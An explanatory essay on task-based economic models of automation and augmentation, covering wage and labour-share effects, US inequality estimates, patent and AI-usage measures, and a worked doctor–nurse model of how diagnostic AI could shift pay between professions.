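# Task-based models of automation and augmentation: why one person's automation can be another's augmentation

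## What does it mean to treat a job as a bundle of tasks?

Task-based models are economic models in which making anything takes a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Economists use them to work out how a new technology changes wages and employment. A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service, such as reading a scan, typing up the result, or telling the patient. A job is a set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do. Automation means a machine takes over a task that people used to do.

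In 2023 the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built on the task model to argue that a machine that replaces one group's skill can make another group's work more valuable. For example, an AI system that diagnoses illness might make doctors' diagnostic skill less scarce and let nurses provide more of the treatment.

Capital is the assets that firms own and use in production, such as machines, software and buildings. The labour share is the part of income from production that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Two inputs are substitutes if a firm can use one in place of the other, such as self-checkout machines and cashiers in a shop. They are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as with autopilots and pilots.

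Comparative advantage determines who does which task. Suppose that in an hour a senior accountant can reconcile twelve accounts or advise three clients, and a junior can reconcile eight accounts or advise one client. The senior is better at both, but gives up four reconciliations for each client advised, while the junior gives up eight. The firm therefore does best if the senior advises and the junior reconciles. The same logic applies between people and machines, so a task goes to the person or machine that can do it at the lowest cost.

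### From skills to tasks

Economists who studied wage inequality in the 1990s mostly used models with two kinds of labour, skilled and unskilled, and technologies that made one kind or the other more productive. These models fitted the rise in the skill premium, the extra pay that workers with a scarce skill earn over those without it, but did little to explain it. Firms with more computers employed more graduates, and economists called this pattern "skill-biased technical change". Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) pointed out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that the phrase labels the correlation without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more useful.

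The older model's wage predictions were a worse problem. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) note in *Tasks at work* that in the model's standard versions, a technology that makes skilled workers more productive also raises the real wages of unskilled workers, even as inequality grows. The model can represent a robot only as more productive capital, which again raises everyone's wages. Yet the real wages of less educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades.

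Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly were routine. Their non-routine list included medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing, where they expected computers to strongly complement people. It also included truck driving and cleaning, where they expected computers to do little to replace or complement people.

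In their model, computers and people are perfect substitutes in routine tasks, so the wage for a unit of routine work cannot stay above the price of the computing that would replace it. If that price falls by 10%, so does the wage. Non-routine work becomes more valuable because it has more routine input to draw on, as when a lawyer argues better with a complete search of the literature. Some workers therefore move from routine to non-routine tasks.

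To check this, they used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, in which US Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 dimensions. They matched the ratings to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 and ranked task use against its 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, the average American job moved up 11.5 percentile points in non-routine interactive tasks and 6.8 in non-routine analytic tasks, and down 8.7 in routine cognitive tasks. Industries that had relied on routine tasks in 1960 later adopted computers faster. They estimated that the task shifts could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which a study that only counted job titles would have missed.

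The 2003 model sorted tasks into fixed categories. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2010) instead uses a continuous range of tasks. Its model determines which tasks low-, middle- and high-skilled workers do, and machines can displace workers at any of these skill levels.

### The model on a line

Number the tasks from 0 to 1, with those that best suit machines at the low end. Machines do every task up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. Assume that firms spend the same amount on every task whatever happens to its price (economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case), and that competition leaves no profit beyond the cost of labour and capital. Machines then earn a fraction *I* of all income and workers earn 1 − *I*. If *Y* is output and *L* the number of workers, the total wage bill is (1 − *I*) × *Y*, and the wage of one worker is

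wage = (1 − *I*) × *Y*/*L*

The first factor is the labour share and the second is output per worker. Automation pushes them in opposite directions. When *I* rises, 1 − *I* falls, and this is the displacement effect: demand for labour drops because tasks have moved to machines. Production also becomes cheaper, *Y*/*L* rises, and demand for labour grows in the tasks that people still do. That is the productivity effect. For small changes,

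% change in wage ≈ % change in *Y*/*L* − (change in *I*)/(1 − *I*)

where the last term is also a percentage. Take an economy in which the machine share rises from 30% to 40% and output per worker starts at $100,000.

| | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | 70% | $70,000 |
| After, no growth in output per worker | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 |
| After, 10% growth | $110,000 | 60% | $66,000 |
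| After, 16.7% growth | $116,700 | 60% | $70,000 |
| After, 25% growth | $125,000 | 60% | $75,000 |

Wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 16.7% (70/60 − 1). The labour share falls to 60% whatever happens to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) generalise this result in *Automation and New Tasks*, where automation always lowers the labour share and may lower the demand for labour even while it raises productivity.

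An economy's chance of clearing that hurdle depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker, and on how easily firms can get more machines. Suppose firms can buy as many as they like at a fixed price. If a machine does the newly automated tasks at half the worker's cost, the equation gives a wage rise of about 12%. If the machine costs 95% as much as the worker, firms still switch, but the wage rises by less than 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second case "so-so" automation. If instead the stock of machines is fixed, the same equipment has to be spread over more tasks. With machines that start at half the worker's cost, output per worker then grows by less than 5% and the wage falls by about 10%.

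Acemoglu and colleagues prove that automation raises the average wage if capital is in unlimited supply at a constant price, markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant. These are long-run assumptions, so the proof does not cover what happens to a worker in the year they lose a task. Within a single industry, the productivity effect also depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If customers already buy all they want, a lower price does little for the industry's workers.

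### More than one kind of worker

The average wage can rise even when the wage of a large group falls. In the same example, suppose that clerks did 20% of all tasks and other workers did 50%. The ten percentage points of tasks that machines take over all come from the clerks, and output per worker grows by 20%. The clerks' share of tasks halves, but output is 20% higher, so their wage falls by 40%. Other workers keep their share of tasks, so their wage rises by 20%. The average wage rises by about 3%.

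This is the simplest case of one person's automation being another's gain. The displacement effect falls on whoever did the task, while the productivity effect reaches everyone. The example exaggerates the clerks' loss by assuming they can't move to other tasks. In practice they would compete for those tasks and push down wages there, so the clerks would lose less and other workers would share the loss. Economists call these changes ripple effects.

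Automation has been going on for two centuries, and on its own it would have shrunk the labour share towards zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the labour share has held up because of new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. Radiology became an occupation because somebody invented the X-ray machine. If the line in the example represents 100 tasks, machines now do 40 of them. Raising the labour share from 60% back to 70% would take about 33 new tasks for people, so that machines did 40 out of 133.

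That is a lot of new work to offset the loss of ten tasks, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo decomposed US industry data and attributed the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

### How much of US wage inequality does automation explain?

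The best-known estimate is from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They concluded that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980. *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* (2026), Autor's slides for an MIT course, explains their method.

They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country. For each group they estimated the share of its tasks that automation had removed, by multiplying three numbers for every industry and adding up the results:

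- the share of the group's wages that came from that industry;
- how concentrated the group was in the industry's routine jobs, compared with the industry's workers as a whole;
- the percentage fall in the industry's labour share that they attributed to automation between 1987 and 2016.

In an invented example, a group earns 40% of its wages in car manufacturing and is one and a half times as concentrated in routine jobs there as the average car worker, and automation has cut the industry's labour share by 20%. Car manufacturing then adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.2, or 12%, to the group's displacement. In the actual estimates, the first two numbers came from the 1980 census, before most of the automation happened. The third was predicted from each industry's use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These three technologies accounted for 45% of the differences in labour share between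 industries, while offshoring, which works just like automation in the model, added only 2%.

They then compared displacement with pay. Between 1980 and 2016, real wages fell by 12% in the fifth of groups with the most displacement and rose by about 26% in the least exposed groups. To check whether the losing groups' wages were already falling before then, they ran the same comparison for 1950 to 1980. The relationship largely disappeared, and the groups that would later lose many tasks had wage growth of about 50%, like everyone else.

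I find no easy way to dismiss that check, but the headline figure is narrower than it sounds.

That check is hard to dismiss, because the slope relating wages to displacement was −1.65 after 1980 and a statistically insignificant −0.28 before. But the headline figure concerns only the wage gaps between groups, which can widen a great deal while a country's total output barely changes. In the figures Autor reproduces, automation accounts for about 80% of the rise in the college premium once ripple effects are included, yet it raised productivity by only 3.4% over the whole period, against an actual rise of 35%. The productivity gain was small because machines took over tasks worth roughly a tenth of GDP and did them about 30% more cheaply, a saving of about 3% of GDP.

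The method also assumes that only routine tasks can be automated, and that within an industry every group loses its routine tasks at the same rate. These assumptions are reasonable for welding robots and payroll software, but much less so for a program that diagnoses illness. When Acemoglu and colleagues later added new tasks to the calculation, automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84% of the change in wages between groups from 1980 to 2016. A group's relative wage fell by 12% if it lost 10% of its tasks, and rose by 8.5% if it gained 10% in new tasks.

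### Where task lists come from

To apply the model to a new technology, a researcher needs a list of what people do at work. For the United States, the usual source is O*NET, the Department of Labor's online database, which breaks each occupation into short descriptions of tasks. Researchers then judge which tasks the technology could do or speed up. Some ask experts or a language model, and others search patents for matching inventions. They combine these judgments into a score for the job's exposure to the technology. In the simplest kind of score, an accountant's exposure is 40% if AI could do or speed up eight of the job's twenty tasks.

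*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared many such scores for AI and found that exposure tends to rise with pay. In high-income countries 5.5% of jobs were highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones. The paper also criticised the scores for measuring only technical feasibility. They leave out cost, law, ethics and social acceptance, which determine whether anyone adopts the technology, and how fast. A high score also doesn't show whether the worker stands to gain or lose. In the wage equation, exposure indicates how far *I* could move, but not whether it will move or what would happen to *Y*/*L* if it did.

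Scores also go out of date. The 2003 list included medical diagnosis and legal writing among the tasks that computers could not take over, because nobody could write down the rules for them. Programs that learn from examples do not need written rules.

### Tasks without jobs

The model places tasks along the line from 0 to 1 but doesn't group them into jobs. Firms buy labour one task at a time, and a worker who loses a task spends the hours on others. Real employers hire a person for a whole job. Autor and colleagues observed that cash machines had taken over many of a bank teller's functions, although the machines could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. The bank then had to decide whether the remaining tasks still added up to a job, and what to pay for it. That decision depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks and on whether the machine took the part that required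 expertise. The wage equation includes neither factor, since it counts every task the same.

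## What is the difference between automating and augmenting?

Cash machines also left bank tellers more time to advise customers, so whether they automated the job or augmented it depends on what the words mean. Economists and engineers use them in at least four ways:

- In the engineering meaning, a machine automates if it does something people already do, and augments if it does something they cannot.
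- In the production meaning, a technology automates if it moves tasks from people to machines, and augments if it lets people produce more per hour in the tasks they keep.
- In the pay meaning, a technology augments the people whose labour it makes more valuable, and automates those whose labour it makes less valuable.
- In the usage meaning, people automate a task by handing it over to a machine, and augment their work by doing the task together with the machine.

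Economists often combine the production and pay meanings, calling a technology augmenting if it makes a person's own work more productive or more valuable. It helps to distinguish the two meanings because a worker can easily become more productive and earn less.

### Copying people or doing what they cannot

The engineering meaning comes from a debate about what computer scientists should build. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the journalist John Markoff contrasted two groups of researchers, one trying to replace people and the other trying to extend human intelligence. He traced the personal computer to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in the second group.

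Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, makes the same distinction and uses it to explain pay. People lose bargaining power when AI copies what they can do, because it then substitutes for them. When AI instead lets them do things they never could before, it complements them, and employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gains. As evidence, he cites the median wage, which has grown more than tenfold since 1820, and notes that an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

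The bulldozer is an awkward example because it moves earth, as people with shovels do, so it counts as automation by the engineering test. It made an hour of the driver's work more valuable and took work from the people with shovels, and we cannot tell from its design which effect was larger.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that we cannot infer a technology's effect on pay from whether it was designed to automate or augment. Computers and the internet do things that people cannot, such as passing information between millions of devices, so Markoff counts them as augmentation. Yet computers displaced bookkeepers and clerks while making educated workers more productive, and the internet mainly benefited people already near the top of the income distribution. Conversely, a machine that copies a scarce skill can benefit people who lack it.

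Their computer example is weaker than it looks. They concede that many people call computerisation automation, and Autor and colleagues' 2003 study treated it as machines taking over routine tasks. If that is right, Brynjolfsson would predict the clerks' losses. The internet is a better counterexample, since it took over few specific tasks. But the test is a poor guide to wages if people applying it can disagree about whether the computer automates or augments.

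### More output from the same hour

The production meaning is older than the debate about AI. Economists traditionally wrote output as

*Y* = *F*(*A*<sub>K</sub> × *K*, *A*<sub>L</sub> × *L*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and the two *A*s measure how productive each is. A labour-augmenting technology raises *A*<sub>L</sub>. If it rises by 25%, 100 electricians can do what 125 did before. A capital-augmenting technology raises *A*<sub>K</sub> and does the same for machines.

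The formula doesn't imply that the electricians will earn more. Suppose an electrician wires four rooms a day and earns $100 for each, and a better tool raises this to five. If the price per room stays the same, daily earnings rise from $400 to $500. If competition pushes the price down to $80, earnings stay at $400. At $70, they fall to $350, even though the tool has augmented the electrician in the production sense.

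*Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies tasks by country, uses a narrower definition of augmentation. It counts a technology as augmenting a task only if it reduces the human labour the task needs, even when a person remains central to the task. A program that cuts the time to write a surgical report would qualify, but one that helps the surgeon attempt a new operation would not, although it fits Brynjolfsson's definition.

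### Five kinds of technology and their effects on pay

To predict how a technology will affect pay, economists need to know what it does to expertise, the know-how that a task requires. Expertise earns a premium only if it is both needed and scarce. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) compares US school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to guard a crossing in one to three days, while controllers need years of training.

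The three economists divide technologies into five classes. They illustrate four with the work of electricians and the fifth, expertise-levelling, with a medical device.

| Class | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
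| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Down | Down |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics and occupancy sensors need installing | Up | Up |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Up for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Up or down |

In the model of tasks on a line, the labour share changes only when tasks move between people and machines or when new tasks appear. A better cable stripper speeds up a task, but the electrician still does it, so the labour share stays the same.

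A cable stripper and a robot can both make wiring cheaper, so customers may order more of it. Electricians do the extra work if they are using the stripper, but more robots do it if the wiring is automated. The robot also makes electricians' knowledge of cabling less valuable in their next job. That loss would be small if anyone could learn cabling in a few hours, so the effect of automation depends on which task the machine takes over.

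Before pulse oximeters, measuring a patient's blood oxygen required someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With the device, one medical technician can do it in moments. The medical technician's work becomes more valuable, while the others' skills become less scarce unless they can move to harder cases. The device automates the laboratory technician's chemical analysis and opens another task to the medical technician.

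Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call only technologies that create new tasks unambiguously "pro-worker", meaning that they make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their claim is partly true by definition. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and the job of Amazon warehouse picker had not existed before. But they describe this as closer to "more work" than to "new work", because the expertise it needed was abundant or easy to acquire. If a new job counts as new work only when it needs scarce expertise, it is not surprising that new work raises the value of expertise. The classification still helps explain past wages, but predicting whether an AI system will help workers requires predicting how scarce the new skills will be.

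Real products also often belong to several classes at once. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment supplier, built an AI assistant that diagnoses faults from photographs and descriptions, and drafts maintenance reports. Engineers who use it reportedly finish those reports in half the time, because the assistant has taken over much of the drafting. It also helps them take on repairs that were previously too difficult, and it may let less experienced technicians compete with them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect the tool to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but there are no wage data to test this.

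### Matching patents to occupations

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller tried to measure automation and augmentation across the whole US economy using the text of patents. They distinguished between what people in an occupation do and what they produce. They used the task descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles for what people do, and the Census Bureau's index of job titles for what they produce. The index lists the specialities within each occupation and grows as new ones appear.

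They then measured how closely the wording of each patent resembled each description and kept the closest matches. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled an occupation's tasks, because the invention might do the work itself, and as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, because the invention might improve or extend what the occupation provides. For example, a patent for a machine that pulls cable through a wall would probably match an electrician's tasks, while one for a fibre-optic connector would match the title of fibre-optic installer.

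Occupations with many automation patents also tended to have many augmentation patents. But occupations with more augmentation patents gained new job titles faster, and demand for their labour grew, while automation patents reduced labour demand and slowed the appearance of new titles. Since growing occupations might attract inventors, the researchers also used variation from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, and reached the same conclusion.

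This is good evidence that the distinction matters for jobs, and it does not require anyone to judge a machine's purpose. But "augmentation" here means that an invention is related to an occupation's output, which is closest to the class that creates new tasks. A cable stripper that speeds up an existing task could easily count as automation, because its patent would describe stripping cables. Each occupation also gets a single score, so the measure cannot separate a novice who gains from an expert who loses. The data end in 2018, so they cannot show the effects of generative AI.

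### Sorting conversations with an AI

Companies that run AI systems can observe how people use the technology, which patents don't show. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of its users' conversations. A classifier sorts the conversations into five types, which the company puts into two groups.

Automation consists of directive use (such as "translate this document") and feedback loops (the user reacts to a draft and Claude revises it). Augmentation consists of task iteration (the user and Claude develop the work together), validation (the user asks Claude to check something), and learning (the user asks for an explanation).

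Anthropic's January 2026 report *Economic primitives* classified 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. The augmentation share rose to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Anthropic's March 2026 report *Learning curves* attributed the increase to small rises in validation and learning.

Companies that connect their own software to Claude through an API use it very differently. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that 77% of API transcripts were automation and 12% augmentation. By February 2026 the automation share had fallen sharply but the augmentation share had risen only slightly, so a larger share must have fitted neither label. This may be because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits a job into many small requests, which the Index counts as separate tasks.

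The results depend heavily on whether feedback loops count as automation or augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) used data from the Index on 3,364 patterns of interaction and concluded that 78.7% were augmentation and 21.3% automation, which it presented as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer". But it counted feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Anthropic's own grouping counts them as automation, which would change the split to 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation. There is a reasonable case for either choice, because a user who asks Claude to make an email more casual has delegated the writing but is still deciding what the email should be like.

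The same work can also get a different label when people switch products. Anthropic (2026), in its June report, found that in chat and Cowork, the company's tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. A writer who switches from chat to Claude Code would probably move from augmentation to automation in the Index, while selling the same articles to the same customers.

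None of these labels shows what happens to pay. A consultant who hands all her formatting to Claude is automating in the usage sense, but her labour may become more valuable if she spends the saved time with clients. A colleague who works through every problem with Claude is augmenting his work, but his fees may fall if thousands of less experienced people can now do the same. To know which outcome is likelier, a researcher would need information that a transcript doesn't contain: what expertise the task requires, who else can now supply it, and how much more of the service customers will buy at a lower price.

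For its June report, Anthropic surveyed roughly 9,700 users on their views of their own prospects and compared their answers with a sample of their sessions. Users with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and job security over the next year, and more likely to report that AI had made their skills more valuable. If delegation were a sign that people's labour was losing value, we would expect the opposite.

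These are expectations rather than wages, and the sample overrepresents computing and mathematics, where about 30% of respondents worked, compared with 4% of American workers. People who already benefit from AI may also be the most willing to delegate to it. The survey covers only people who use Claude. Studies that combine the Index with employment records can include people who don't use Claude, but they have to infer how AI affects those people from the tasks in their jobs.

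### The word processor under all four meanings

When authors wrote by hand or on a typewriter, a typist often made the clean copy and retyped heavily corrected pages. Word processors let authors correct the text on a screen and print it. This made writing easier for authors and removed much of the typists' work.

| Meaning | Author | Typist |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Augmentation: the program can search or reformat a whole book in seconds | Automation: it produces the clean copy that a typist used to make |
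| Production | Augmentation: more finished pages per hour | Augmentation while typists use it to correct pages, then automation as the retyping disappears |
| Pay | Augmentation if the extra pages sell without lowering the price much | Automation: accurate typing is less scarce |
| Usage | Augmentation: the author writes and revises with the program | No label if the author does the typing, because the typist never uses the program |

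The word processor moved some of the typing to the author rather than the machine. It was also an expertise-levelling technology, because it made mistakes so easy to correct that a poor typist could produce a perfect page.

Authors could welcome this because they earn their living from what they write, and typing was only a way to get it onto paper. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make this point about Hollywood screenwriters, who accepted word processors but went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The economists regard both tools as automation technologies. Word processors saved screenwriters time, whereas AI threatened to make storytelling skill cheap.

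The patent measure might even classify the word processor as augmentation for typists. "Word processor" became a job title for people who typed documents on the new machines, so patents for the technology would closely match the name of an occupation that it later shrank. An index of conversations would record the author's sessions as augmentation and contain no data on the typist.

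## How can automating diagnosis hurt doctors and help nurses?

Word processors made accurate typing less scarce, which hurt typists and helped people who could write but not type. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI could do something similar to diagnosis. A doctor making a diagnosis predicts the cause from the symptoms, and machine learning is built for this kind of statistical prediction. Medical schools select students largely for diagnostic ability and spend much of the training on it. Nurses may be better than doctors at day-to-day care or at helping patients cope with stress, but they can't make full use of those skills while they depend on someone else for the diagnosis.

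In 2021 the United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000 a year, and 3 million jobs for registered nurses. Nurses, pharmacists and paramedics could take on work that only doctors do now if AI could diagnose illness. Agrawal and colleagues call this a "Turing Transformation", in which a machine takes over a scarce skill, many more people can then do the rest of the job, and workers' total pay rises while the skill premium shrinks. The name responds to Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap", in which machines that copy people concentrate wealth and power.

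Agrawal and colleagues first published the model in June 2023 as a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A month later, *Do we want less automation?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) made the argument in the journal *Science*. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) made the related argument that AI could let more workers do high-stakes tasks now reserved for doctors and other elite experts.

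### Doctors and nurses before AI

The model describes an industry that sells treated cases. Each case needs a diagnosis (task 1) and the rest of the patient's care (task 2), so output is

*Y* = min{*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>}

where *y*<sub>1</sub> is the number of diagnoses, *y*<sub>2</sub> is the number of patients cared for, and "min" picks the smaller of the two. Ten diagnoses and care for six patients make six treated cases, and the other four diagnoses are wasted.

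Let the price of a treated case be 1, and measure all pay in the same unit. Everyone has two hours to work and can care for one patient an hour. A doctor can also diagnose one patient an hour, but a nurse manages only 0.2. The result depends on four other numbers:

- *w* = 0.3 is what anyone can earn per hour outside the industry.
- *b* = 0.3 is the share of output lost if one person no longer does both tasks.
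- *c* = 0.4 is the price of an AI diagnosis.
- *a* = 4 is the number of workers for each doctor, counting the doctor, so there are three nurses per doctor. (The 2021 American figures would make it about 5.)

The loss *b* might arise because the person treating a patient learns things that help with the diagnosis, or because handing a patient over takes time. Before AI, an employer can organise the work in three ways.

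| Who does the work | Value of output | What the workers could earn elsewhere | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor does both tasks | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One nurse does both tasks | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| A doctor diagnoses for two hours and a nurse gives care for two hours | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the nurse spends an hour on a fifth of a diagnosis and then needs 0.2 hours for the matching care. In the third row, the pair would treat two cases if splitting the job caused no losses, but splitting it reduces their output by 30%.

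Doctors are the scarce workers, so employers want the arrangement that leaves the most over per doctor. Here, that is hiring doctors to do everything. In general, employers prefer this to splitting the job if 1 − 2*w* > 2(1 − *b* − 2*w*), which simplifies to 2*b* > 1 − 2*w*. With *w* = 0.3, they prefer it if splitting the job reduces output by more than 20%.

A doctor's pay for the two hours is then between 0.6 and 1.0, because the doctor would leave for less and the employer would lose money by paying more. Agrawal and colleagues do not model the bargaining, but pay will be near the top of the range if doctors are scarce. Nurses earn 0.6 in other work.

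### What changes when AI can diagnose

With AI, an employer can hire anyone to give care for two hours. The job is now split between a person and a machine, so the worker completes 1.4 cases instead of 2. The employer buys 1.4 diagnoses at 0.4 each, which costs 0.56 and leaves 0.84. The general formula for what remains per worker is

2(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

An employer gains by hiring a nurse on these terms if this is more than the 2*w* that the nurse could earn elsewhere, which is equivalent to (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) > *w*. The example meets this condition, since 0.42 is more than 0.3.

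The number of workers, rather than diagnosis, now limits how many patients the industry can treat. Employers therefore compete for nurses as well as doctors, and can pay each of them up to 0.84. A nurse's pay rises by as much as 40%. A doctor who earned 1.0 loses 16%, because knowing how to diagnose no longer earns extra pay. A doctor who earned only 0.7 would gain.

Agrawal and colleagues note that total wages in the industry rise from between 0.6 and 1.0 to 4 × 0.84 = 3.36. This rise is larger than the workers' actual gain, because the three nurses were already earning a total of 1.8 elsewhere. Including those wages, the four workers earned at most 2.8 before AI, so their total rises by at least 20%.

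The paper's test for whether AI is worth adopting has the same problem. Before AI, only the doctor works in the industry, but the test subtracts what all four workers could earn elsewhere from the value of the doctor's output. This understates the old arrangement's value, so some AI systems, such as one that costs 0.55 per diagnosis, pass the test even though they would lower workers' total earnings.

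| Loss from splitting (*b*) | AI's price (*c*) | Highest pay with AI | Nurse who earned 0.60 | Doctor who earned 1.00 | Total for four workers (2.80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Stays in other work | No change | 2.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.63 | +5% | −37% | 2.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.84 | +40% | −16% | 3.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.12 | +87% | +12% | 4.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | +100% | +20% | 4.80 |

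Doctors' and nurses' interests conflict only at some AI prices. If splitting the job reduces output by 30%, nurses gain once an AI diagnosis costs less than 0.57, but the best-paid doctors gain only once it costs less than 0.29. Below 0.29, the extra output from a doctor who stops diagnosing and spends both hours on care outweighs the loss of the skill premium. If the price keeps falling, a doctor might therefore have good reason to oppose diagnostic AI at first but not a few years later.

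These results depend on how the loss *b* works. In the formula, splitting the job slows down the person but wastes none of the AI's diagnoses. If the employer instead had to buy two diagnoses to complete 1.4 cases, the AI would cost 0.8 and leave only 0.6 per worker, so nurses would gain nothing.

### Why don't doctors carry on as before?

Agrawal and colleagues compare an industry in which nobody uses AI with one in which everybody does. But when the AI costs 0.4, the most productive arrangement is for only nurses to use it, because a doctor who does both tasks alone produces 1.0, while a doctor who uses the AI produces only 0.84 after paying for it. If employers compete for doctors and the price of treatment stays at 1, doctors still earn 1.0 and nobody loses.

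In this model, AI therefore hurts doctors only if something else changes too. The obvious possibility is that the price of treatment falls. One doctor used to treat one case in the two hours, and now the three nurses treat another 4.2 between them. Patients may not want more than five times as much care at the old price. If the price falls while the AI still costs 0.4, pay changes as follows.

| Price of a treated case | Nurse using AI | Doctor working alone | Total for one doctor and three nurses |
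|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, before AI | 0.60 (in other work) | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 3.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 2.74 |

At 0.90, nurses gain 17% and doctors lose 10%, the pattern Agrawal and colleagues predict. At 0.85, nurses still gain a little, but the four workers together earn less than before. Below about 0.83, nurses would do better in other work. Patients gain from every price cut, and workers are patients too, so a fall in total pay does not mean people are worse off overall.

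Joshua Gans, one of the model's creators, accepts that workers' total income may fall when expertise stops being scarce, just as a competitive industry makes less profit than a monopolised one. But when Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson declined to call expertise-levelling technologies clearly pro-worker, he replied in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education levels expertise too. Universal education ended the advantage of the few who could read and write, yet he knows of nobody who thinks it was bad for workers.

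The comparison with schooling is persuasive on scarcity, and I would judge experts' losses by the same standard in both cases.

The comparison between AI and literacy is weaker on ownership, because people who learn to read keep the skill for life, whereas a nurse who diagnoses with AI depends on a company that can raise the price.

Doctors who already rely on nurses can also lose without any fall in the price of treatment. This can't happen in the model because splitting the job reduces output so much that the industry employs no nurses before AI, although real hospitals employ many. Suppose instead that splitting the job reduces output by only 10%. A doctor who diagnoses and a nurse who gives care then treat 1.8 cases together. There are three nurses for every doctor, so a nurse's pay stays at 0.6, and the doctor can earn up to 1.2.

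When the AI is available at a price of 0.4, a nurse can earn up to 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08 by working with it. A doctor who wants a nurse's help now has to match that, which leaves the doctor with 0.72. The doctor would earn 1.0 working alone and 1.08 giving care with the AI, so the doctor's best option has fallen from 1.2 to 1.08, while the nurse's pay has risen by 80%. Doctors lose here because they used to profit from nurses' lack of a better alternative, which the AI now provides. This version supports the 2023 argument better than the original numbers do.

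### A world with only doctors

Agrawal and colleagues adapted their model from the one in Daron Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2021). The main difference is that Acemoglu assumed every worker has the scarce skill, so *a* = 1 and there are no nurses to benefit.

With the original numbers, a doctor is worth 1.0 doing both tasks and 0.84 giving care alongside the AI. Adopting the AI would lose 0.16 per doctor, so employers have no reason to do it if they and the doctors can agree on pay. If they adopted it anyway, the most a doctor could earn would fall from 1.0 to 0.84. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this would be a Turing Trap.

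Doctors can lose even if no employer installs the AI, because employers can threaten to install it. Suppose an employer could hire someone to give care for 0.6, which is what workers earn elsewhere. Using the AI would then leave the employer with 0.84 − 0.6 = 0.24. A doctor who does both tasks has to leave the employer at least as much, so can earn at most 0.76. That maximum is 24% lower than before, although the doctor does the same work. The threat is weaker if the employer would have to pay more than 0.6 for the care, as it probably would if doctors were in short supply.

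Statistics on AI use would miss this kind of loss, since they would show a hospital that does not use AI and doctors whose jobs have not changed. The loss would also be hard to find in wage data, because a researcher would have to know what the doctors would have earned if the AI did not exist.

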